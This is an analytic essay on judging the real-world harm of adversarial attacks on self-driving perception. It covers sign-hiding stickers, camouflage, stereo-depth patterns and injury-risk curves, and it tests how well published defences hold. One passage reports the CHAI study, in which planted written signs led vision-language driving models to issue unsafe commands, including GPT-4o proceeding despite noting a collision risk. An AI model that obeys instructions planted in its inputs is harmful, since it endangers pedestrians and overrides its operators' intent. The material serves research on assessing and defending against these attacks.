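Three drives per combination is also very few. An attack that works on half of all drives would still fail on all three about one time in eight. Wang and colleagues reply that each drive gave the car many chances to detect the sign, that the results never varied between drives, and that more repetitions would have taken so long that the daylight would have changed. These are fair points about the overall pattern, but zero successes in three drives doesn't prove that a particular combination is safe.

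The test speed matters more. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph, at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 25 mph it takes less than five. The slow approach gave each car more time to detect the sign, so the attack's low success rate may understate the risk at road speed.

The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands. "At least" is hard to justify because there is no evidence that a brand uses the same system in every model.

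### Every moment, or any one of them

Wang and colleagues found a design in three of the four cars that may explain part of the low success rate. They call it spatial memorization, meaning that the car stores a detected sign until it has passed the sign's location. To test for it, they parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three cars still responded as if the sign were there, although an ordinary tracker would typically have dropped it within about three seconds.

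Spatial memorization makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose the car has *n* detection moments on its way to the sign, that an attack succeeds at moment *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and that the moments are independent. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed every time, because one detection is enough for the car to store it:

P(hidden) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once:

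P(appears) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

A hiding attack must succeed at every moment, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. With five moments and a 50% chance at each, the hiding attack works 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack 96.9%. For the same probabilities, the appearing attack is always at least as likely to work, because any attack that succeeds at every moment also succeeds at least once.

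When the team recalculated the results of earlier attacks on this basis, the success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. These are white-box figures, so even an attacker with full knowledge of the detector would often fail. The correction also reversed the ranking of two attacks proposed in one earlier paper. By the usual per-image measure, the paper's hiding attack was about three times as effective as its appearing attack, but after the correction the hiding attack succeeded 45.1% of the time and the appearing attack 87.6%.

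Spatial memorization cannot fully explain the results on the parking roof, though. The car that two attacks fooled has this memory for stop signs, while the only other car that recognises stop signs lacks it and resisted all six attacks. Two cars are too few to prove much, but the results suggest that the detector also matters a great deal.

Not every driving system acts on a single detection. In the simulator tests with patterned shirts, a false stop sign on one pedestrian's clothing made the model more likely to report a stop sign but never stopped the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that the error had to persist, and that the pattern's size also mattered. The same pattern stopped the car when they put it on a signpost in place of the real sign, or enlarged the pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a sign. A formula that assumes one detection is enough would have greatly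 overestimated the effect of this attack.

### Ten chances to detect the sign at the crossing

The invented sticker hides the stop sign at 70% of detection moments. Assume that a vulnerable car gets ten such moments before it has to brake, that they are independent and that one detection is enough. The chance that the car misses the sign altogether is then

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or about 2.8%.

About 34 of the 1,200 vulnerable cars that pass in 30 days would run the sign, rather than 840. Under the same assumptions, a sticker that created a false stop sign at 70% of moments would succeed on almost every approach, and one that did so at 10% of moments would succeed on 65% of approaches.

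The least believable assumption behind the 2.8% is that misses in successive images are independent. Those images show the same sticker in nearly the same light from nearly the same angle, so whatever makes the classifier miss the sign in one will probably make it miss the sign in the next. Suppose the sticker causes a miss in 95% of images on half of all approaches, perhaps on dull days, and in 45% on the other half. The average is still 70%, but the chance of ten misses in a row rises to about 30%. In the extreme case, where the sticker works for the whole of an approach or not at all, the chance is 70%.

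Variation with distance has the opposite effect. If the sticker always works at the seven farthest moments and never at the three nearest, the average is again 70%, but no car runs the sign. In the 2023 simulations, stickers also worked from afar and failed close up. Those simulations deleted detections independently of one another within each distance band, so long runs of misses were rarer than they may be on a real street.

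Flashing lights can cause detection errors that come in groups. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a car with emergency lights through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and ran four detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that a car was present stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it swung to below 0.4 for three of the four, and the swings depended on the flash pattern. Adding a tracker did not solve the problem. The detectors were open-source, not Tesla's own, and a sticker does not flash. Still, treating the video frames as independent would have given a wrong estimate of how long the car could stay undetected.

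The assumption that one detection is enough matters even more. Under the Apollo setting, the tracker requires four detections in a row. With ten independent moments and a 30% chance of detection at each, that doesn't happen on about 96% of approaches. The same sticker and detector would then cause 1,150 cars to run the sign instead of 34. An attack can therefore succeed more often against the whole system than against the detector alone.

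The figure of ten moments is also a guess. A car travelling at 25 mph that could first detect a clean sign from 30 metres, and needs 10 metres to brake, would record about 36 images before it had to start braking. With 36 independent moments, the chance of missing the sign is close to zero if one detection is enough, and about 82% if the tracker needs four in a row.

Wang and colleagues avoid counting images by dividing the approach according to how long the car needs to store a sign. Their measure for hiding attacks is

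*f*₁^(*m*/*n*) × *f*₂^(*m*/*n*) × … × *f*ₙ^(*m*/*n*), where *m* = *d* ÷ (*v* × *t*).

Here *d* is the distance from which the system can detect a clean sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. The approach contains *m* periods of length *t*, each giving the system one chance to store the sign. The researcher measures *f*, the average share of images in which the attack succeeds, in each of *n* distance bands. The exponent divides the *m* chances equally among the bands.

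For the invented sticker, *f* is 0.7 throughout, so the success rate is 0.7 to the power *m*. At 25 mph with a detection distance of 30 metres, a storage time of one second gives 2.7 chances and a success rate of 38%. If a single image is enough, there are 54 chances and the rate is practically zero. The ten moments in the worked example correspond to a storage time of about 0.27 seconds. Because the true time is unknown, the team averages over times from 0.05 seconds to one second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The average for this sticker is about 21%, over seven times the 2.8% in the worked example.

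Both numbers are calculated rather than measured. The averaged measure still multiplies the chances as if they were independent, and it includes the last few metres, where a detection comes too late to stop the car. The sticker's developers could avoid much of this by counting approaches instead of images. They would film many complete approaches in different light and report the share in which the detector failed to find the sign before the braking point, separately for the one-detection rule and the four-in-a-row rule. They would then have data in place of the independence assumption, but they still wouldn't know which rule a particular car follows.

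### False distances and written orders

An attack can affect the brakes without changing a label. Some vehicles estimate distance with stereo cameras, which compare the views from two side-by-side lenses. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that repeating patterns can make this comparison go wrong. On one commercial stereo camera, an obstacle could seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. The attack needs no adversarial machine learning, and it also worked on deep-learning models that estimate depth.

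The researchers tested this at all three levels: on depth-estimation algorithms and models, in the CARLA simulator at up to 40 km/h, and in a real driving set-up. In the real set-up, half a second of attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the physical tests used a real vehicle at a controlled facility, with the pattern on the back of another vehicle. At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels less than six metres in half a second.

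This resembles an appearing attack on a system that has to react quickly. Emergency braking would be useless if it waited several seconds for confirmation, so the later stages have little time to reject a false alarm. For a pedestrian, it would be worse if an obstacle seemed 20 metres too far away, but in the braking result the obstacle seemed too close. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that ordinary repeated patterns can cause the same mistake, and the university gives the stripes of a fence as an example. In an impact statement, that would lower the misuse uplift and raise the value of publishing, since the hazard exists without an attacker.

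Written signs can cause an error even later in the chain. Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words, to decide what the car should do next. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with misleading instructions in the scene to see whether such a model would obey them. In one test image, people were crossing the road and the model correctly chose to stop. With a sign added, it chose to turn left, towards the people crossing, even though it still identified them.

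A second sensor would not help much here, because it would only confirm that the pedestrians are there. The mistake is in the decision, so a remedy has to act on the decision, for instance an emergency brake that works independently of the model.

The driving results come from still images and a small robot car. On driving photographs that the team had not used to develop the signs, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen command 81.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL, an open-weight model, the rate was 51.3%, but it was already 33.1% without a sign, so the attack raised it by only 18.2 percentage points.

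For the robot car, the researchers printed the signs and put them on or beside a second vehicle that blocked the way. GPT-4o then gave the command to proceed for 88% to 93% of the photographs, up from about 4%, and InternVL did so for 42% to 54%, up from about 17%. In one case, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

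*Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026) reports that this robot drove itself through the halls of an engineering building and that the signs overrode its navigation. The test was physical, but a hallway has no traffic and a small robot has few of a road car's safeguards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

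## Estimating how likely and how severe an injury is

A car that runs a stop sign breaks a traffic rule but may not injure anyone. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, classes a hidden stop sign as a traffic-rule violation and a hidden vehicle ahead as a safety hazard. An impact statement about the sticker therefore also needs to estimate how often a missed sign leads to a collision and how severe the resulting injuries are. Vehicle engineers already have methods for rating both.

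### How engineers rate a hazard

ISO 26262 is the international standard that carmakers use to manage dangerous failures in a vehicle's electronics. Engineers following it rate each hazard in three ways:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** is the chance that the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high).
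- **Controllability** is whether the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D requires the strictest engineering. If none of the class numbers is zero, adding them gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

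Controllability can greatly change a hazard's rating. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applied the standard on behalf of the US road-safety agency. It rated the hazard of the system steering too little to keep the car in its lane as B if the driver was paying attention and D if the driver was not. It cites one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others suggesting that a driver's attention may take around 10 seconds to return to the road. At 25 mph, a car travels about 8 metres in 0.7 seconds and 112 metres in 10 seconds. A driver whose car has missed a stop sign may get no warning.

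For self-driving cars with no human fallback, Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard and assigned the worst controllability class, C3. Controllability also covers the actions of people near the vehicle, such as a pedestrian who sees that the car isn't slowing and steps back. The sticker makes the pedestrian less likely to step back, because they may trust the sign.

An author can borrow these three questions, but the resulting letter rating would be misleading in an impact statement because it sets how carefully engineers must work and does not give a probability of injury. ISO 26262 also deals with malfunctions, not with attackers who can choose where to attack.

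### How engineers rate an attack

A companion standard for cyber security, ISO/SAE 21434, does consider attackers. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023), engineers rate the impact on road users from negligible to severe in each of four categories: safety, finances, the vehicle's operation and privacy. The safety rating comes from ISO 26262. Engineers then rate the attack's feasibility from very low to high and combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

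The standard leaves users to decide what the ratings mean in practice. One accepted way to judge feasibility is to score the attacker's effort on five factors. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give the points that EVITA, a vehicle security research project, uses for each factor. A total of 0 to 9 points means the attack is easy and gets the top feasibility rating of 5. A total of 14 to 19 gets a 3, and 25 or more gets a 1.

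The developers of the invented sticker could score it like this. All the points rest on their own judgement.

| Factor | Sticker, no paper published | Sticker, printable design published | Bag over the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 10 (up to six months) | 0 (a day or less) | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 0 (layperson) | 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (the detector is open-source) | 0 | 0 |
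| Access | 1 (brief, few signs) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (ordinary computer and printer) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Feasibility rating | 3 | 5 | 5 |

This puts a number on the misuse uplift, but the number depends on how the team describes the attacker's goal. Under EVITA's rule for alternatives, a goal is as feasible as the easiest way of reaching it. If the goal is to make cars drive through the crossing, covering the sign with the bag is already rated 5, so publication doesn't change the rating. If the goal is to make only automated cars do so while the sign stays visible, the bag would not work, and publication raises the rating from 3 to 5. The team should state which goal it has scored.

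Many countries legally require carmakers to do this kind of work. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text of a United Nations rule on vehicle cyber security, requires a manufacturer to carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each vehicle type and manage the risks it finds. Authorities must refuse to approve a vehicle without that assessment. The manufacturer must also keep the assessment current and monitor for new threats after selling the cars. In the European Union, these rules have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the British approval authority.

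It is less clear whether the regulation covers a sticker. UNECE defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. But it defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and the sticker does not touch any component of the car. Either way, the regulation places the duty on manufacturers, not researchers. An impact statement that reports the time, skill, access and equipment an attack needs would still give a manufacturer's security team information it can use directly.

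### Impact speed and the risk of death

Neither standard gives the probability that a pedestrian will die. An author can estimate this using risk curves, which researchers fit to records of real crashes. The curves use the car's speed at impact, which may be lower than its travelling speed.

The best-known American curve comes from the AAA Foundation's *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian’s Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Brian Tefft, 2011), which used crashes from 1994 to 1998. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled 20 studies from six countries, 15 of them on deaths. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) used 202 American crashes from 2015 to 2022. The table gives the impact speed at which the risk of death reaches each level.

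| Risk of death | AAA Foundation | Hussain and colleagues | Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 mph | 23 mph | 31 mph |
| 50% | 42 mph | 37 mph | 42 mph |
| 75% | 50 mph | 43 mph | 48 mph |
| 90% | 58 mph | 50 mph | 53 mph |

The speed limit at the invented crossing is 25 mph. At that speed, interpolating between the published points gives a risk of death of about 12% on the AAA Foundation's curve, 13% on the pooled curve and 3% on the newest curve.

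The estimates differ fourfold at an ordinary town speed, and the pooled figure is probably too high. Many older studies included too many fatal crashes, because investigators record those most carefully, and only five of the 20 studies corrected for this. Hussain and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. But Tefft did correct for the excess of fatal crashes, so it cannot explain why his figure is also high. Monfort and Mueller had expected today's larger vehicles to increase the risk of death and were surprised to find a lower risk at low speeds.

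The newest curve does not cover the pupils at a crossing near a primary school. Monfort and Mueller left out everyone aged 15 or under because a child's height changes where the vehicle strikes the body. Old people are also at higher risk than average. The AAA Foundation found that a 70-year-old hit by a car at 25 mph faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. The team should use the range from 3% to 13% and say that the low end comes from data on people aged 16 and over.

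The choice of curve can change the ISO 26262 rating. One method in the standard puts a crash in S3 if the chance of the two most severe grades of injury is above 10%, and in S2 if the chance of at least a serious injury is above 10%. If the chance of death is used for the two most severe grades, a 25 mph collision is S3 under the older curves and S2 under the newest. With medium exposure (E3) and a driverless car (C3), the collision is rated C under the older curves and B under the newest.

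Counting only deaths also leaves out serious injuries that people survive. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary of the same research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts the risk of serious injury at 32% at 25 mph, about ten times the risk of death on that curve. The risk also varies with the type of vehicle. At 27 mph, a car of median height had a 30% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian, compared with 62% for a pickup truck of median height.

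A car that detects a person late may still do much less damage than one that hits them at full speed. If a car travelling at 25 mph detects someone 5 metres ahead and immediately brakes hard, at 6.0 metres per second squared, it will hit them at about 18 mph. On the newest curve, the risk of death at that speed is about 1%. Counting every late detection as a collision at full speed will therefore overstate the harm.

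Pedestrians are the most vulnerable of the road users a car might hit. *Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) used German crash records to compare road users in collisions with the front of a car. The risk of a serious injury reached 10% at a closing speed (how fast the two approach each other) of 18 mph for a pedestrian, 27 mph for a cyclist, 30 mph for a motorcyclist and 70 mph for a car driver. If a car runs the stop sign and hits a pedestrian at 25 mph, the pedestrian's risk of a serious injury is therefore above 10%, while the car's passengers are fairly safe.

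### Whether the car still detects the person

Pedestrians may also be harder for the car to detect. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) wrote malware called RoboTack and tested it in simulation on the Apollo driving software. The malware altered camera images before they reached the software, so that a person or vehicle seemed to move out of the car's path or disappear. The attack caused accidents in 84.1% of runs with pedestrians and 31.7% of runs with other vehicles.

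They attribute this to the laser scanner, which detected vehicles at distances where it did not yet detect pedestrians, so the software had less other data on pedestrians to rely on when the camera images were wrong. The malware typically had to alter 14 images in a row (about 0.9 seconds of video) to make a pedestrian disappear, and 48 (about 3.2 seconds) to make a vehicle disappear.

The two percentages are a poor measure of how much worse pedestrians fare in general. Each is the better result from two sets of runs. Across both sets, the rates are 83.3% for pedestrians and 22.4% for vehicles, a slightly wider gap. The driving tasks also differed. In the pedestrian runs, the car was cruising at 45 km/h when a pedestrian crossed illegally in front of it, while in the vehicle runs it was following another car in the same direction. The car closes on the pedestrian much faster than on the other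 car, and this alone could account for part of the gap.

Timing mattered even more. RoboTack used a small neural network to choose the most dangerous moment to begin the attack. When Jha and colleagues started it at random moments instead, the accident rate fell to 10.4% and 3.5% in the two sets of runs with pedestrians, and to 4.4% and 2.8% in those with vehicles. A sticker can't be timed to take effect when somebody steps into the road. The team counted a run as an accident if the car's safety margin fell below 4 metres, even without contact, because the simulator halted when objects came within that distance of each other.

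RoboTack needs access to the car's camera feed, so its success rates are weak evidence of what a vandal on the pavement could do. The point about the laser scanner still applies to a vandal's attack, so a second sensor may protect a pedestrian less well than it protects a car.

Even without an attacker, detectors miss some people more often than others, and the clearest gap is between children and adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that the algorithms of the time performed clearly worse on children, and *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) found the same with newer ones. The 2023 study tested eight detectors on four image sets, and the difference between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. On average, the detectors had a "20.14% higher miss rate for children". This probably means percentage points, since the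 study measures bias as the difference between two miss rates.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Bias Behind the Wheel* found similar average miss rates for people with dark and light skin, but its results led the researchers to examine brightness separately. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which tests detectors in bad weather, describes earlier findings that detectors miss people with darker skin more often, especially at night. An average over day and night could hide such a gap. The invented vandal's sticker stays up day and night, so the team would have to check for a gap in both.

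These miss rates should not be used directly in a collision estimate because, like the sticker's 70%, they were measured on separate images. Size may explain part of the gap for children, because a small person takes up less of the picture. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines this by comparing miss rates among pedestrians of similar height in the image. If size explained the whole gap, the gap would shrink as the car got closer, though perhaps too late for the car to stop.

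### The record of real injuries

Ideally, an author would check an estimate against real cases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, has an entry on stop-sign stickers. It reproduces IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), a news article about the experiment by Eykholt's team. The article reports no injury, but anyone who counted entries without reading them could mistake this one for a case of misuse.

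A search that finds no malicious case would be weak evidence that none has happened, since the police could mistake a sticker for ordinary vandalism. Authors who report such a search should give its date and search terms, and say whether investigators would have recognised an attack.

Cars have hit people after detection problems that involved no attacker. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* cites the accident in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian whom its software had detected only with low confidence. Cases like this show that a detection error can lead to a collision, but not how often an adversarial sticker would cause one.

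Crash rates for driverless fleets are not enough to estimate the harm from an attack either, because they come from ordinary driving past unaltered signs. They could still help estimate how often a car fails to avoid a person in front of it, as long as the fleet's detector and sensors are similar to those of the cars being assessed. Most driverless taxis carry laser scanners, but many privately owned cars with driver assistance do not.

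### Working the numbers for the crossing

With no record to go on, the team has to build its estimate from parts. The chance of a collision each time a vulnerable car passes is

P(car misses the sign) × P(someone is crossing) × P(car also misses that person).

The second and third probabilities should apply to the occasions when the car has missed the sign, which may not be typical ones.

In 30 days, 1,200 vulnerable cars pass a single sign. The team considers a worse case in which people put copies of the sticker on 25 similar signs, and vulnerable cars pass them 30,000 times.

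| Quantity | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Passages by vulnerable cars | 30,000 | Assumed, including the share of cars that use the detector |
| Car misses the sign | 0.028 | Calculated from a measured 70% and an assumed ten independent detection moments |
| Someone is crossing in front of the car | 0.02 | Calculated from a measured 300 crossings a day and an assumed six seconds for each |
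| Car also misses that person | 0.001 | Assumed |
| Person dies if hit at 25 mph | 0.03 to 0.13 | Read off curves that researchers fitted to real crashes |

The first three probabilities multiply to

0.028 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00000056,

or 5.6 collisions in ten million passages. Over 30,000 passages that makes about 0.017 collisions. Put another way, if vandals did this in 60 different cities, the team would expect about one collision in total.

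If the car misses the person one time in ten instead of one time in a thousand, the expected number of collisions rises to about 1.7, with about 0.5 serious injuries and between 0.05 and 0.22 deaths. Both calculations assume the same sticker with the same success rate. The team's experiment did not measure how often a car that misses the sign still detects the person, and that rate determines whether the sticker is a remote danger or a likely cause of injury.

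The other inputs are uncertain too. If the car's tracker needs four detections in a row, the result is about 34 times as high. The choice of injury curve changes the number of deaths by a factor of about four. The assumption about detecting the person changes all the results by a factor of 100, so it matters most, though by less than the first calculation might suggest.

The errors may also be correlated. A tracker that is slow to accept a sign could also be slow to accept a pedestrian, and glare that hides one may hide the other. If both values are pessimistic, the estimate is about 58 collisions. That is not a believable forecast, because someone would surely inspect the signs after the first few collisions, but it shows that the 0.017 should not be relied on alone. Shen and colleagues give another reason for caution. They ran attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed,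 weather and lighting, and found that results for the detector often contradicted results for the whole vehicle.

The 2% chance that someone is crossing has a similar problem, because it assumes that the 300 crossings are spread evenly over 24 hours. If half of them fall in the hour around the start of school, someone is on the crossing for up to 25% of that hour, or somewhat less if the children cross in groups. Many of the cars will pass in the same hour, and most of the people crossing then will be children, whom detectors miss more often.

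No one could confirm the low estimate by watching the road, either. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5.6 in ten million would take about 5.4 million passages without a collision. Testing the detector on people at the crossing is far more practical, particularly on the approaches where it has missed the sign.

One in a thousand may be a reasonable guess for a car with good sensors, but given Spivey and Watson's braking tests, it is not a safe assumption for every car on sale.

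An attack that hides the pedestrian needs a different calculation, because the attack itself determines whether the car detects the person. At 25 similar crossings without a stop sign, the same 30,000 passages would produce about 600 encounters with someone in the road. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a car that relied on its camera hit a pedestrian wearing a shirt designed for this attack in about 7% of runs at 25 mph. If one pedestrian in a thousand wore a similar shirt, the expected number of collisions would be 600 × 0.001 × 0.07, or about 0.04. That is more than twice the low estimate for the stickers.

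## Checking what robustness work can mitigate

The collision estimates for the crossing assume that nobody does anything about the sticker. In response to this worry, impact statements in attack papers often include the prediction that the attack will help others build better defences. A reader can check much of this prediction by finding out whether a defence exists, whether it still works once an attacker knows about it, what drawbacks it has in ordinary driving, and whether it would ever reach the cars at risk.

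### A camouflaged Audi

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) is a good test case because it includes an experiment to support the promise. The paper presents BEVCA, a printed camouflage that hides a car from driving systems with several cameras. These systems merge the camera views into one bird's-eye-view (BEV) map of the surroundings and look for vehicles on it.

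The team covered a full-size Audi with the camouflage and recorded it from many distances and angles. On three models that the attack treated as black boxes, the camouflage removed an average of 51.18% of the detections made when the car had its normal paint. These results show success only at the component level, because no automated vehicle drove towards the Audi.

In a three-sentence impact statement, Lyu and colleagues concede that "malicious users" could misuse the method, but write that it "primarily serves as a valuable tool" for strengthening driving systems through adversarial training, testing and detection. They do not mention the people in either the camouflaged car or the car that fails to detect it.

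Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. In its standard form, the developer looks for model settings θ that

minimise the average, over images *x* with correct labels *y*, of [ the maximum, over allowed changes δ, of *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ],

where *f*θ is the model and *L* measures how wrong its answer is. The maximum inside the brackets does most of the work. At every training step, the developer's program searches for the change that does most damage to the model as it is at that moment, so the model trains against an attack that keeps adapting. This is expensive, because each step contains an attack of its own. It also guarantees nothing, because the search may overlook a worse change.

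Lyu and colleagues used a simpler method, generating 500 simulated images of a car in their finished camouflage and training each model further on them. They then tested each model against the same camouflage from other camera positions. The table shows results for five of their eight models. The first three scores are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more vehicles with fewer false alarms. The other two measure how well the model marks out the area that vehicles occupy. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

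| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99% |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26% |
| Cross View Transformer | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 | 86% |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 | 141% |

The team writes that retraining "substantially restores performance across all models" and gives BEVFormer-base and the Cross View Transformer as examples. That description is generous to BEVFormer-tiny, which recovered only a quarter of the performance it had lost.

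The result for Lift-Splat-Shoot is odd in the other direction. After retraining, it did better on the camouflaged car than it had on the normally painted one. Resistance to camouflage alone can hardly explain this. A more likely cause is the extra training on simulated pictures of this Audi. The models had been trained on real street photographs and did badly in the simulator at first. An earlier round of training on 500 simulated images had doubled BEVFormer-base's score for the normally painted car, from 0.309 to 0.618, and another 500 may have helped regardless of the paint. The team could have separated the two effects by retraining a second set of models on 500 more pictures of a normally painted car.

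Lyu and colleagues also give no scores for normal paint after retraining, so a reader can't tell whether the retrained models got worse at detecting ordinary traffic.

The most important missing result is a test of the retrained models against camouflage redesigned to fool them. Without it, the 0.615 is evidence only that a model can learn to recognise a car in one pattern it has already seen. An attacker could run the design process again with the retrained model as the target, or reuse the old camouflage if that worked better. The model's score against an attacker who is free to choose is therefore at most 0.615, and may be far lower. The original design took about 20 hours on one graphics card, so the missing test would have taken about a day.

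The team answered "yes" to the NeurIPS checklist question about describing safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, and pointed to the same impact statement. That statement lists ways defenders could use the attack, but none of them limits what anyone else can do with it, and the code is public.

### Thirteen defences that failed

An adaptive attack is redesigned with knowledge of the defence it faces. The best-known demonstration of why this matters is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of each of thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Most of these defences added no robustness.

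Nearly all the developers of these defences had run what they considered adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. When Tramèr and colleagues contacted them, all but one team replied and accepted that the new attacks worked. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that, before 2020, researchers had already evaded ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples, and then seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR in 2018.

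Neither acceptance at a leading conference nor the developers' own tests are good evidence that a defence will hold, since all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed. This is not a failure rate for defences in general, because they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas. They also allow that some of the techniques may work in another form.

One of their lessons, which applies directly to BEVCA, is that a model will not resist a stronger attack if the attack used in training does not reliably find the model's weaknesses. Several teams had combined their defence with adversarial training and got a weaker result than adversarial training alone. The training attack in the BEVCA experiment was a single fixed pattern, which is about as weak as a training attack can be.

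All thirteen defences concerned digital inputs, but *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives little reason to expect defences against physical attacks to do better. The team first tested a defence that caps unusually strong signals inside a person detector. Against patches of the usual size, the defended detector scored above 53 out of 100 in average precision, compared with 37 for the undefended one. When the team made the patch 50% wider, the defended detector still scored above 60 against a version designed for the undefended detector, but the defence's benefit disappeared against a version redesigned to counter it.

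The same team then printed a shirt and trousers designed to defeat many defences at once. In videos of two people turning on the spot, the clothes hid the wearer from an undefended detector in 96% of frames, and from each of nine defended versions in more than 64%.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. That is less true now. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured how many published defences language models could break on their own. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the defences implemented in real research code, and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. Both models are well out of date, so current models can probably break more. A lack of expert time is therefore a weaker excuse for skipping the adaptive test than it was in 2020, and less of an obstacle to attackers.

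For the invented sticker, the difference between the two kinds of test is easy to put into cars. Suppose the team retrains the detector on pictures of the sticker, and the sticker now hides the sign at only 10% of detection moments. The team then designs a new sticker against the retrained detector, and this one works at 55% of moments. With ten independent moments per approach, the number of cars out of 1,200 that would run the sign is:

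| Test | Sign hidden at | If one detection is enough | If the tracker needs four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector and sticker | 70% of moments | 34 | 1,150 |
| Retrained detector, same sticker | 10% | 0 | 49 |
| Retrained detector, redesigned sticker | 55% | 3 | 991 |

The third row shows that retraining nearly removes the danger only for cars that act on a single detection. For the others, it prevents about one missed sign in seven. An impact statement should use the third row, because the second row alone could lead the team to write that retraining nearly removes the danger for all cars. If the team has not run the third row's test, the statement should call the defence untested against an attacker who adapts.

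### Guarantees for small patches

Certified defences avoid this contest between attacker and defender. For each image, the developer proves that no patch within stated limits can change the classifier's output. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains that this guarantee also covers adaptive attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied one of these defences, PatchCleanser, to a set of German traffic signs. It works by covering parts of the picture:

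1. The program lays out 36 overlapping square masks, so that any patch of the permitted size fits entirely under at least one of them.
2. It classifies the image 36 times, each time with a different mask in place. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
3. If they disagree, it takes each answer outside the majority and adds a second mask, in every position in turn. If the answer never changes, the program returns it. If no such answer survives, it returns the majority's.

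To certify an image, the developer checks that the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. This is enough for a proof because some mask covers the patch completely, and with that mask in place the classifier answers correctly whatever second mask the program adds. A wrong label can't hold under every second mask, because one of them will cover the patch and restore the correct label.

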